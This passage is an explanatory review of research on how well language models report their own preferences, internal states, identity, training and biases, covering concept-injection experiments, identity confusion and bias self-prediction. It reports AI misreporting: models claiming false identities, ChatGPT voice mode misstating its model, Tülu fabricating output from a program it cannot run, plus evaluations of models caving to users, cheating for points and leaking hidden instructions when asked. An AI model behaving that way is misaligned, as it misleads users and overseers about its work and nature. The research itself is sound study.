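|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
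| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7 | −0.3 | 100 | −30 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 300 | 0.1 | −30 | −3 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 45 | −0.2 | 50 | −10 |
| Age of building (years) | 0 | 2 | 20 | −0.1 | −30 | 3 |

The contributions add up to −37. A positive total would favour hotel A, so Prometheus prefers hotel B, which is farther out, smaller, worse rated, noisier and older. Someone using common sense would nearly always pick A. The researchers estimate the model's weights from many such choices, as in the study of people, and then ask it in separate conversations how heavily it weighs each attribute. Those conversations don't include its earlier choices, so the model can't work out the weights from them.

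The next table shows three invented reports that a model might give if it really did choose by these weights.

| Attribute | Weight behind the choices | Good report | Middling report | Common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 100 | 80 | 60 | −80 |
| Room size | −30 | −20 | 20 | 40 |
| Guest rating | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Noise | 50 | 20 | 0 | −60 |
| Age of building | −30 | −20 | −40 | −40 |
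| Correlation with the real weights | | 0.91 | 0.55 | −0.57 |

Across all 500 attributes, GPT-4o's reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.50. The middling report illustrates what such a score can look like. It is right about Prometheus's liking for distant hotels, but it misses his fondness for noise and wrongly lists big rooms as something he likes, so a user who relied on it would learn something but also be misled.

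These scores are still far better than guessing. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave reports that correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

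It is less clear where the reports came from, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact like "Prometheus likes distant hotels" alongside the habit of choosing them, so a model could recall the fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Singh and colleagues add that an outsider could estimate the weights by asking the model for enough choices, as the researchers did. The reports, if reliable, would still save that outsider a lot of work.

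### A shared cause inside the network

Atkinson and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to find the source of its reports. They repeated the task at different points in the model's fine-tuning. They use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy, measured as the correlation between the weights the model reports and the weights behind its choices.

The model learned to make good choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had an accuracy of only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and the accuracy of its reports to 0.83, even though it had not been trained to report anything.

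A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. The researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, one layer at a time, to find out what had changed. The later version depended on layers five or six positions earlier in the stack than the first version did. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model already had ways of putting information into words but could use them only on preferences stored early enough in the stack.

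An experiment on a smaller, 40-layer model supports this. When the researchers trained all its layers, the model acted on the preference it had learned but described that preference poorly. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much better, while training only later layers never produced accurate reports. So a model can learn a preference well enough to act on it but store it where it isn't used when the model describes itself.

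The researchers then looked for an internal sign that a report was grounded. They built 32 pairs of models and taught both models in each pair the same new character from the same examples. One was built on the early version of Qwen, whose reports were poor, and the other on the later version. Both models chose well, and the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to a model's choices and to its reports.

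This gave two lists of numbers for each model, showing how much each component mattered for each task. The cosine similarity between the lists is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as the others to recover the same share of the effect.

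This is probably the most direct evidence that some of a model's reports about its decisions are based on its internal states. Choices and reports seem to depend on the same stored preference, so changing that preference would change both. The method also works without anyone reading the reports, which could be useful when nobody can check what a model says.

However, the results give good reasons not to treat the method as a lie detector. The two groups' scores overlap, so a model's score may not show which group it belongs to. All the models with accurate reports were also built on one version of Qwen, and all the others on another, so some other difference between the versions might explain part of the gap. Across 100 characters within the early version alone, the correlation between the similarity score and accuracy was only about 0.20.

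The delay before reports became accurate may not be typical. It did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 models, and when Qwen could reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The study also tested only preferences that were simple weighted sums, so it is unclear whether the method would work on more complex decisions.

### Planting a concept in a model's activations

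Lindsey changed a model's activations directly, without first training a preference into it, and tested whether it detected the change. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He could then add this pattern to the activations while the model answered a different question, a method called concept injection.

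Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. The model then had to say whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before naming the word. The order mattered because injecting a thought about bread, for example, might have made the model say "bread" even if it had not detected the injection.

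Lindsey injected representations of words into Claude Opus 4.1's activations, and the model detected the injection and named the word in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models he tested reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Chance can't easily explain the correct answers, since he used 50 different words. The written prompt was the same in every trial, so the difference between trials with and without an injection must have come from the activations.

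The failures were often strange. After Lindsey injected "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The explanation at the start also mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 had noticed the planted concept. Anthropic has released much more capable models since then, so the 20 percent figure may be out of date.

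Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in its activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The transcript was the same in both cases up to the model's answer, so the answer depended on something only its activations contained, even though Lindsey had put it there.

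### Noticing something without knowing what

To check whether disturbing a network just makes it say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran tougher checks on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts.

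Lederman and Mahowald asked each model whether a thought had been injected into a different model. The models had no evidence about this, but with injections at many layers they said yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves. At those layers, a "yes" is not good evidence that a model noticed anything about itself. Qwen did better at some other layers, but at one setting there it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of its reports reflect real detection.

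The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting an injection. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers at its best layer for detection, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9 percent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

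Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier than its right ones. They appeared about 12 words into an answer, while right guesses sometimes came after about 43 words. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the planted concept less if the injection was in later layers. This suggests that the model first detected a disturbance, and named the right concept only if the continuing injection pushed it towards that word.

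They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation. A chatbot with this kind of self-knowledge could correctly tell a user that something had affected its answer but misidentify what it was.

In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that the models had direct access to the injection, because the models detected it better in themselves than in another model. They later found that the question about another model had used a longer prompt, and that a similarly long prompt about the model itself also led to few detections. A fairer comparison left a smaller gap, and they are now less confident in that conclusion.

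### The "gaslight" test

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection from an odd prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the activations unchanged and opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi." They then asked the usual question about injected thoughts. A model that specifically detected changes to its activations should say that there had been no injection.

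Four of the five open models that Singh and colleagues tested often reported an injection when there was only a gaslight prompt. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials without one and reported 10.9 percent of the real ones, but it also reported an injection after 48.5 percent of the gaslight prompts. The fifth model, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported anything, so it missed nearly all the real injections too. The models did no better when the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B labelled real injections as injections 40.2 percent of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6 percent of the time.

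The result undermines the claim that these models recognise injections as injections. They might only be noticing that something is unusual. They could still be noticing something about their internal states, because text about sushi changes those states too. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them.

Their experiment also differed from Lindsey's in ways that may matter. They couldn't test the Claude models he used, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the injection that worked best was at layer 2 of about 80, whereas Lindsey's worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. An injection so close to the input may well look more like a change to the text.

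### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances to its internal states. They found a more complicated mechanism than would be expected if detection were just a general tendency to say yes. Some components of the network, which they call gates, push the model to answer "No" by default. A very large number of earlier components each respond to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates so that the model can report detecting something.

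The researchers checked this by resetting the gates to their normal levels during an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they made the model begin its answer by saying that it had detected a thought, resetting the gates had a smaller effect on how often it named the concept, reducing the rate from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Like Lederman and Mahowald, they conclude that detecting a concept and naming it are mostly separate processes.

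The models learned to tell injections from ordinary trials in post-training. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, training on example dialogues didn't help, but the ability appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is surprising because such comparisons can't reward a model for describing its activations correctly, and Macar and colleagues don't know why the training produces the ability.

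Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect disturbances in its internal state. When the researchers removed an internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Models that learn to deny having thoughts may therefore deny detecting a disturbance even when they have detected it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard such tasks are. They had a model read nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations. Early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the classifier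 scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent.

The classifier found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time even in a network with random weights, so some of the information was there before any training. A strong disturbance leaves an obvious trace, and learning to report it may be quite easy. The experiment doesn't show that OLMo used the same trace as the classifier, but its early results show that a model can contain the right answer and still be unable to give it.

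The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. The same finished model scored 89.6 percent when the disturbance was at the first layer and 37.7 percent when it was a few layers later. A single success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can report its internal states in general.

### What would count as introspection

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. Comșa and Shanahan accept any causal link between a state and an accurate report of it, while Binder and colleagues require an answer that a stronger model with the same training data could not give. Lindsey's definition includes recognising a state before describing it, though he admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this recognition.

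Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation: the model must represent its own states as states, rather than just react to them. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number in the network gets too high. Its reports could be accurate, and the altered activations would cause them, but the rule would only be reacting to the number, not introspecting. Even a model that passed their gaslight test might work this way.

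This is a reasonable standard for claims about self-awareness, but it is hard to test, and Singh and colleagues don't offer a decisive test. They suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. Users may not need a model's reports to meet this standard. A report can be useful if it reliably matches the model's internal state, just as a smoke alarm is useful if it goes off when there is smoke, whether or not it understands anything.

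The experiments do show that some self-reports are grounded in the model's internal states. Lindsey changed activations without changing the prompt, as did Macar and colleagues, and the reports changed. Atkinson and colleagues found that choices and accurate reports about them shared internal causes. If introspection just means producing accurate, grounded reports, some models can do it in these settings. A model's statements about itself are therefore not always just learned phrases.

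Researchers still dispute whether models have a general ability to monitor themselves. The successful reports concerned short answers, simple trained preferences or large artificial disturbances. None of the experiments showed that a model can identify which of many ordinary influences shaped a long answer, which is what users usually want to know when they ask why.

A report grounded in a model's internal state can still include confabulated details. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept related to text in capital letters, but also called it "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could confirm that the model had detected and roughly identified the concept, but he could not check the rest of the description and suspects that the model made some of it up.

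## What models say about their training data and identity

The way pretraining adjusts a language model's weights explains why it leaves no catalogue of documents. A program gives the model some text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight to make those tokens more likely:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the model's prediction error rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short. Suppose a news article moves one weight from 0.5000 to 0.4998, and a recipe then moves it to 0.5003. The model keeps only 0.5003, much as a bank balance reflects every deposit without listing any of them. The article's web address and date enter the calculation only if they appear in its text. Post-training adjusts the same weights and leaves no log in them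 either.

When users ask a model about its training and identity, it can make four kinds of claim, and it can be right about one kind and wrong about the others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | "I am GPT-6" | The provider's record of which model produced the answer |
| When its knowledge ends | "My knowledge ends in June 2024" | The developer's collection dates, and tests on events from known months |
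| Which documents it saw | "Your novel was in my training data" | A search of the training data |
| How developers trained it | "People rated my answers" | The developer's account of each training stage |

### Chatbots that give the wrong name

The Chinese company iFlytek had to deny that its Spark model was a rebranded ChatGPT. Spark had apparently named OpenAI as its developer, and when a user asked for technical details of its service, it gave a link to OpenAI's. iFlytek blamed training data that contained such links. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and several like it. Google's Bard, for example, answered in Chinese that Baidu had developed it and Google had not.

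Li and colleagues asked 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" and found that seven of them, or 26 percent, were confused about their identity. Outputs are usually similar only between versions of the same model, and when the researchers compared outputs, those of the confused models differed too much for them to be copies. They concluded that the models had hallucinated their false identities. The differences in output are good evidence against simple rebranding, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a developer trained a new model partly on ChatGPT's answers. Such training could teach the model ChatGPT's name while leaving most of its other outputs different.

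### How 220 examples taught Tülu 3 too much

Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1, sometimes makes the opposite mistake and credits Ai2 with other companies' models. Ai2 published all of Tülu 3's training examples, so Murray, Qi and colleagues could look for the cause (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026).

Researchers used a program that starts from a description of what is wrong with an answer, in this case that it says Ai2 created an AI model. The program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of answers in the training data and counts the features their prompts share. Of the 1,000, 212 came from prompts that asked who had created an AI model. The data contains only 220 prompts about Tülu's identity among 940,000 examples, or about one in 4,300, but these were enough to teach the model its maker's name.

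They also seem to have taught Tülu too broad a rule. An example in which a user asks Tülu who made it, and it answers "Ai2", fits both "when someone asks who made you, answer Ai2" and "when someone asks who made an AI model, answer Ai2". Examples about Tülu alone don't show which rule its developers meant. Ignorance of who made other models is a less likely explanation for the mistake, at least for Claude, which Anthropic announced nine months before Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff.

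Murray and colleagues did not retrain Tülu without the identity prompts, so their evidence for this explanation is only correlational. They did use retraining to test a similar error. About 250 training examples taught Tülu to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but it also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained without those examples, or with added examples about real inventors, made the error less often.

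If the explanation is right, the same learned association produces both Tülu's correct answer about itself and its false answers about other models. In that case, Tülu's answer about itself is accurate but not grounded.

### A single line in the prompt

A product's hidden instructions can greatly affect how well a model identifies itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models which AI they were, then which version of Claude, Gemini and GPT they were. At least two of these three version questions had a false premise for any model. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o corrected the false premises every time. Through OpenAI's API, where it had no hidden instructions, GPT-4o routinely answered the Claude question by saying it was based on Claude 2.0. The one time it denied being Claude, it called itself GPT-3.

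The app's instructions probably made the difference, because they apparently began by stating that the model was ChatGPT. In another experiment, Lehr and colleagues supplied a similar line themselves and asked GPT-4o to match words like "me" and words like "they" to either GPT or Gemini. When the line named ChatGPT, 98 percent of the model's answers paired "me" words with GPT or "they" words with Gemini. When the line named Gemini, only 6 percent did.

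Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did much better. Lehr and colleagues tested four of them through APIs without any hidden instructions: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Reasoning may help a model notice a false premise, but the study can't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because developers may also have taught these models more about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 also had an easier test, because the premise of the question that most misled the other models was true of it.

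### False identities under pressure in 2026

More recent models can still get their identity wrong when users ask indirectly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts designed to draw out false answers. One prompt describes a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now and asks the model to complete a recording that begins "This creation was developed by". If a model avoided the question, another AI system asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups.

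MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82 percent of its conversations, or 96 percent counting hedged and fictional answers. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B scored at or near zero. Newer versions of the same model often did far better than older ones. The rate of direct false claims fell from 61 percent in Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6, and from 74 percent in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent in Qwen3.6-Plus.

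These figures don't show how often the models misidentify themselves in ordinary use. Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when users ask directly, but they did not test this. Another language model judged all the answers, and the researchers found in a partial check that it was inconsistent about which false claims were direct.

The models most often claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain see this as a possible sign of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, but they describe their evidence as only correlational. Distillation would explain the pattern, since developers are most likely to copy the leading companies' models. But web pages probably also mention those companies more than others, and a model might pick up the names there. GPT-4o, a leading company's own model, also claimed to be Claude when the question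 suggested it, so such a claim does not prove that a model was trained on Claude's outputs.

### When a product contains several models

In September 2026 a video of ChatGPT's voice mode went viral because the chatbot repeatedly said that "seventeen" has three e's. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it had also said it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass difficult questions to a stronger one, but it had not done so in the video.

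The false claim was close to a true one. When OpenAI announced GPT-Live in July, it said that GPT-Live would pass harder questions to GPT-5.5 and later to newer models (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ten days before the video appeared (OpenAI, 2026). If voice mode was already using GPT-6 for some questions by then, "GPT-6" would have been a fair description of part of the product but not of the model that miscounted.

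It is unclear where the chatbot got the name GPT-6. GPT-Live came out about two months before GPT-6, so its original training is an unlikely source. Its hidden instructions may have named GPT-6 as the model to consult, or the user may have mentioned it. The mistake matters because the user was in effect judging GPT-6 by another model's answers.

Products also change quickly. The journalist Zac Hall reported another set of improvements on 23 September, ten days after the video (*OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*, 2026). A description of voice mode that was correct in early September could have been out of date by the end of the month.

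### Knowledge cutoffs

The term "knowledge cutoff" has at least two meanings. It can mean the date of the newest document in a model's training data, or the date up to which the model knows events well. The second date is usually earlier, because people keep writing about an event for months or years, and a model that finishes training soon after the event is trained on only the first reports.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of questions about events in January, 70 percent for March, 30 percent for May and almost none for June. Its developer could truthfully say the data runs to the end of May, while a careful user might check its answers about events from February onwards. The model can't grade this test itself because it lacks the correct answers to the questions it misses. It could estimate its cutoff from the latest events it can describe, but the estimate would probably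 be too early because its training data contains so little about the final months.

Training text also contains other chatbots' statements about their cutoffs, so a model could repeat an older product's date, just as GPT-4o repeated the name of an older Claude. The most reliable source for a model's cutoff is the date the developer provides, usually in hidden instructions. In July 2025, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat the text above their message, and its output included "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06". When they got Claude Sonnet 4 to do something similar, it gave August 2023 as the date of its last update.

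Those replies are self-reports too, because the researchers got them by asking the models. August 2023 looks much too early for a model released in May 2025. Claude may have reproduced a line from an older prompt in its training data. A model can invent or misquote hidden instructions like any other text, though the quotation format can make them look authoritative. Where a company publishes its prompts, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps, the published version is better evidence.

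### Reciting a text and knowing where it came from

A novelist who asks a chatbot "Were you trained on my book?" may get a confident answer that is only a guess. The model might say yes if the book is famous and no if it is obscure, just because large collections of text are more likely to include famous books. Either answer could still be correct.

The novelist can get a different kind of evidence by asking the model to continue a passage from the book. If the model reproduces two distinctive paragraphs word for word, without a search tool and without the paragraphs in its context window, its training data almost certainly contained them. The novelist can check the output against the book, and the model's own "yes" adds very little to that evidence. The model might even reproduce the paragraphs and answer "no" when asked whether its training data included the book, because it can learn to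 continue a text without learning where the text came from.

A model's recitation of a passage can't show whether the developer used a licensed copy, a pirated copy or a review that quoted the passage. Failure to recite it is even weaker evidence about the training data, because models can't reproduce most of the text they learn from, and developers can train them not to reproduce copyrighted text.

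A search of the training data is a much better test, but outsiders can run one only on models with published data, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Such searches can also reveal influences that users would be unlikely to guess. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested computer code. They analysed its post-training data instead of asking it for an explanation, and found that the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, with 85 percent of those uses in a single collection of coding examples.

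Training data can also teach a model to behave as though it had abilities it lacks. In one collection of maths problems used to train Tülu, 65 percent of the answers call on a Python program for algebra. Tülu can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the program's output. Many of the problems also use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu called on the program 50 percent more often and got fewer answers right. A user who saw the invented output could easily think that Tülu had checked its work.

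### Training as a traumatic childhood

Models can often describe in general terms how developers train them, and can sometimes describe a trait they gained from fine-tuning. Neither requires memory of the training, though some of their accounts read like memories.

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch*. The chatbots described pretraining as a chaotic childhood, reinforcement learning (in which developers reward some outputs over others) as punishment, safety testing as betrayal, and replacement by newer models as a constant threat. *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the results as stories of "punishment, vigilance, and shame".

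The researchers also gave the models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The results depended on the method, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT, Grok і Gemini пройшли психотерапію* (2026). When ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire at once, they recognised it and gave answers typical of a healthy person. In gradual, therapy-style sessions, all three models reached or exceeded the clinical thresholds for several disorders. Scores that change this much with the format are poor evidence of a lasting condition.

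Khadangi and colleagues tested over 525 sessions whether the therapy setting explains the stories, and their results suggest that it does so only partly. A therapist's question about a client's early years assumes that the client had early years, and a model trained on many accounts of therapy can fill in the rest.

Removing the earlier conversation changed the frequency of these themes by only 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The long session therefore does not fully explain the themes, though it may have had a modest effect. Restrictions on wording cut explicit training terms by 93 percent, but the models paraphrased the same ideas. The same kinds of themes also appeared in a performance evaluation outside therapy, where Grok produced significantly more of them.

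The models seem to have a fairly stable way of talking about training, which different prompts can bring out. But a performance evaluation isn't a neutral comparison, because it also invites talk of criticism and failure, and the models could tell a stable story without remembering their training. Everything factual in these accounts, such as the use of internet text, human feedback and adversarial testing, is public knowledge, and stories about mistreated robots and anxious patients could supply the emotional language. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training shapes the Assistant from characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant did not yet exist during pretraining and could not have experienced it as a childhood.

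A better test would be to change the training and see whether the model's account of it changes. Researchers could, for example, build two assistants from one base model, give both the same text about AI, and use reinforcement learning on only one. If both described being punished, that description would have come from the text. If only the assistant trained with reinforcement learning did, that would be some evidence that its account depended on that training, but not that the training had hurt.

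### When the answers are reliable

A model's claims about its identity and training are most reliable when its developer supplied the information and it is still current. Users can therefore generally trust a chatbot in a company's own app about who made it. They have less reason to trust that answer in another company's app, or to trust what a chatbot says about its exact version, which they can check in the release notes or the app's settings.

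The supplied fact also has to answer the user's question. "GPT-6" may have been a current and correct name for a model that ChatGPT's voice mode could consult, but the user wanted to know which model was talking. Similarly, a developer may give the date of a model's newest training data to a user who wants to know how recent an event the model can discuss reliably.

Developers very rarely tell a model which books, articles or websites they trained it on. So a chatbot that correctly gives its name, maker and training cutoff may still be guessing when a novelist asks whether it was trained on a particular book.

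## What models say about their own biases

A developer can state a model's name and knowledge cutoff in its hidden instructions, but can't describe the model's biases there until someone has measured them. Chatbots answer questions about their biases anyway, often with stock phrases learned in post-training that would be the same whatever those biases were.

A more useful answer would name a difference in behaviour that somebody could check. In this sense, a model is biased if it treats two cases differently although they differ only in an attribute such as a person's sex, race or political party. To measure a bias, researchers write a case, change that one attribute, leave everything else alone, and compare the answers across many such pairs:

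bias = share of favourable answers for group A − share for group B

Suppose a model shortlists 620 of 1,000 job applications under men's names, and 580 of the same applications under women's names. Its bias is 4 percentage points in favour of men's names. Whether a difference is unfair is a separate question. For example, a person's age may be relevant to a 30-year loan but not to a library card.

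Researchers need many pairs of applications because a model's answers vary partly by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of approving an application from either group, comparing 50 answers per group will often show a gap of 5 or 10 percentage points by chance alone. The need for many pairs also makes it hard for a model to detect its own biases. When it assesses one application, its context window doesn't contain the same application under another name, or the other pairs needed for the comparison.

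### GPT-4 and the management workshop

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 for prejudice indirectly. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben, even though it overwhelmingly disagrees with statements like "women are bad at managing people".

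GPT-4 had also done well on standard bias tests. One test includes questions about people that can't be answered from the text provided, and GPT-4 correctly identified them as unanswerable 98 percent of the time. Another involves yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios. In a supplement to their article, Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered yes 90.8 percent of the time when the person was Black and 89.2 percent when the person was white.

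To look for subtler biases, the researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Their version asks a model to write one of two group names after each word on a list. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five arts and humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for scoring such answers, which here works out as:

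score = share of "girl" subjects that are humanities + share of "boy" subjects that are sciences − 1 = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. When choosing between "white" and "black", GPT-4 scored 1 on one list by writing "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

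The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes with over 33,000 prompts. They found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes and weaker biases in decisions, also for 19. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs.

Some of the word scores are weaker evidence of racism than they look. "Black" has gloomy meanings that have nothing to do with people, and a model could pair it with "tragic" for that reason. In the supplement's main large-scale run, the average score was 0.71 for the words "black" and "white" but −0.03, practically zero, for names associated with Black people. The hiring decisions are better evidence because they are about people and resemble something a user might ask for. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

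Rejecting a sexist statement is also not quite the same as reporting on one's own behaviour. GPT-4's disagreement with "women are bad at managing people" accurately shows what it will endorse, but doesn't predict what it will do with Julia and Ben. People can also sincerely hold egalitarian views and miss their own biases.

Bai and colleagues came closer to testing a self-report when they had GPT-4 review its own outputs for problems. It flagged very few, but it was checking for categories like harassment, hate and violence, so the choice of Ben over Julia would have passed even if GPT-4 could recognise it as biased.

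### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

A more direct test is to ask a model how often it will do something and then check how often it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine behavioural evaluations. These covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to users, cheating for points, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, and several kinds of conduct by agents (models that carry out tasks with software). Six of the twelve entries were small and mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

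To test whether a model gives in to users, the researchers had it answer exam questions, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer and asked it to predict that rate.

A model can correctly predict which subjects it gives in on most while misjudging how often it gives in. Suppose it gives in on 50 percent of law questions, 30 percent of history questions and 10 percent of physics questions. If it predicts 20, 10 and 0 percent, its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real rates but are 20 points too low on average. A model that predicts 0 percent for every subject, as Llama 3.3 70B did, gets no credit for predicting how the rates differ between subjects.

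The table shows the average correlations with the models' real behaviour, and those for demographic bias alone.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation; model asked about itself | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Description of the situation; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Exact test questions; model asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.26 |
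| Exact test questions; model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Exact test questions; average of what other models predicted about themselves | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.31 |

When the models had only a description, their reports about themselves were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Giving them the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but this is not good evidence of self-knowledge. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour at least as well, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it even better. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the average correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for that of the other models.

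The models also made poor use of their own records. When they were given records of their behavior in other parts of an evaluation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

The models' explanations of their own biases seem to come from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had never seen a job applicant's file could predict how those who had read it would explain their judgments of the applicant.

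For some behaviours, self-knowledge could add little. On the knowledge evaluation, models found the same subjects hard, and only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Much more of the variation in demographic bias was model-specific, so the failure of self-knowledge matters more there. The bias evaluation compared models' decisions about loans, jobs, parole and similar matters for people from different demographic groups with their decisions for a 40-year-old white man. However, the results come from only seven of the twelve entries, because chance variation obscured the real differences in the other five.

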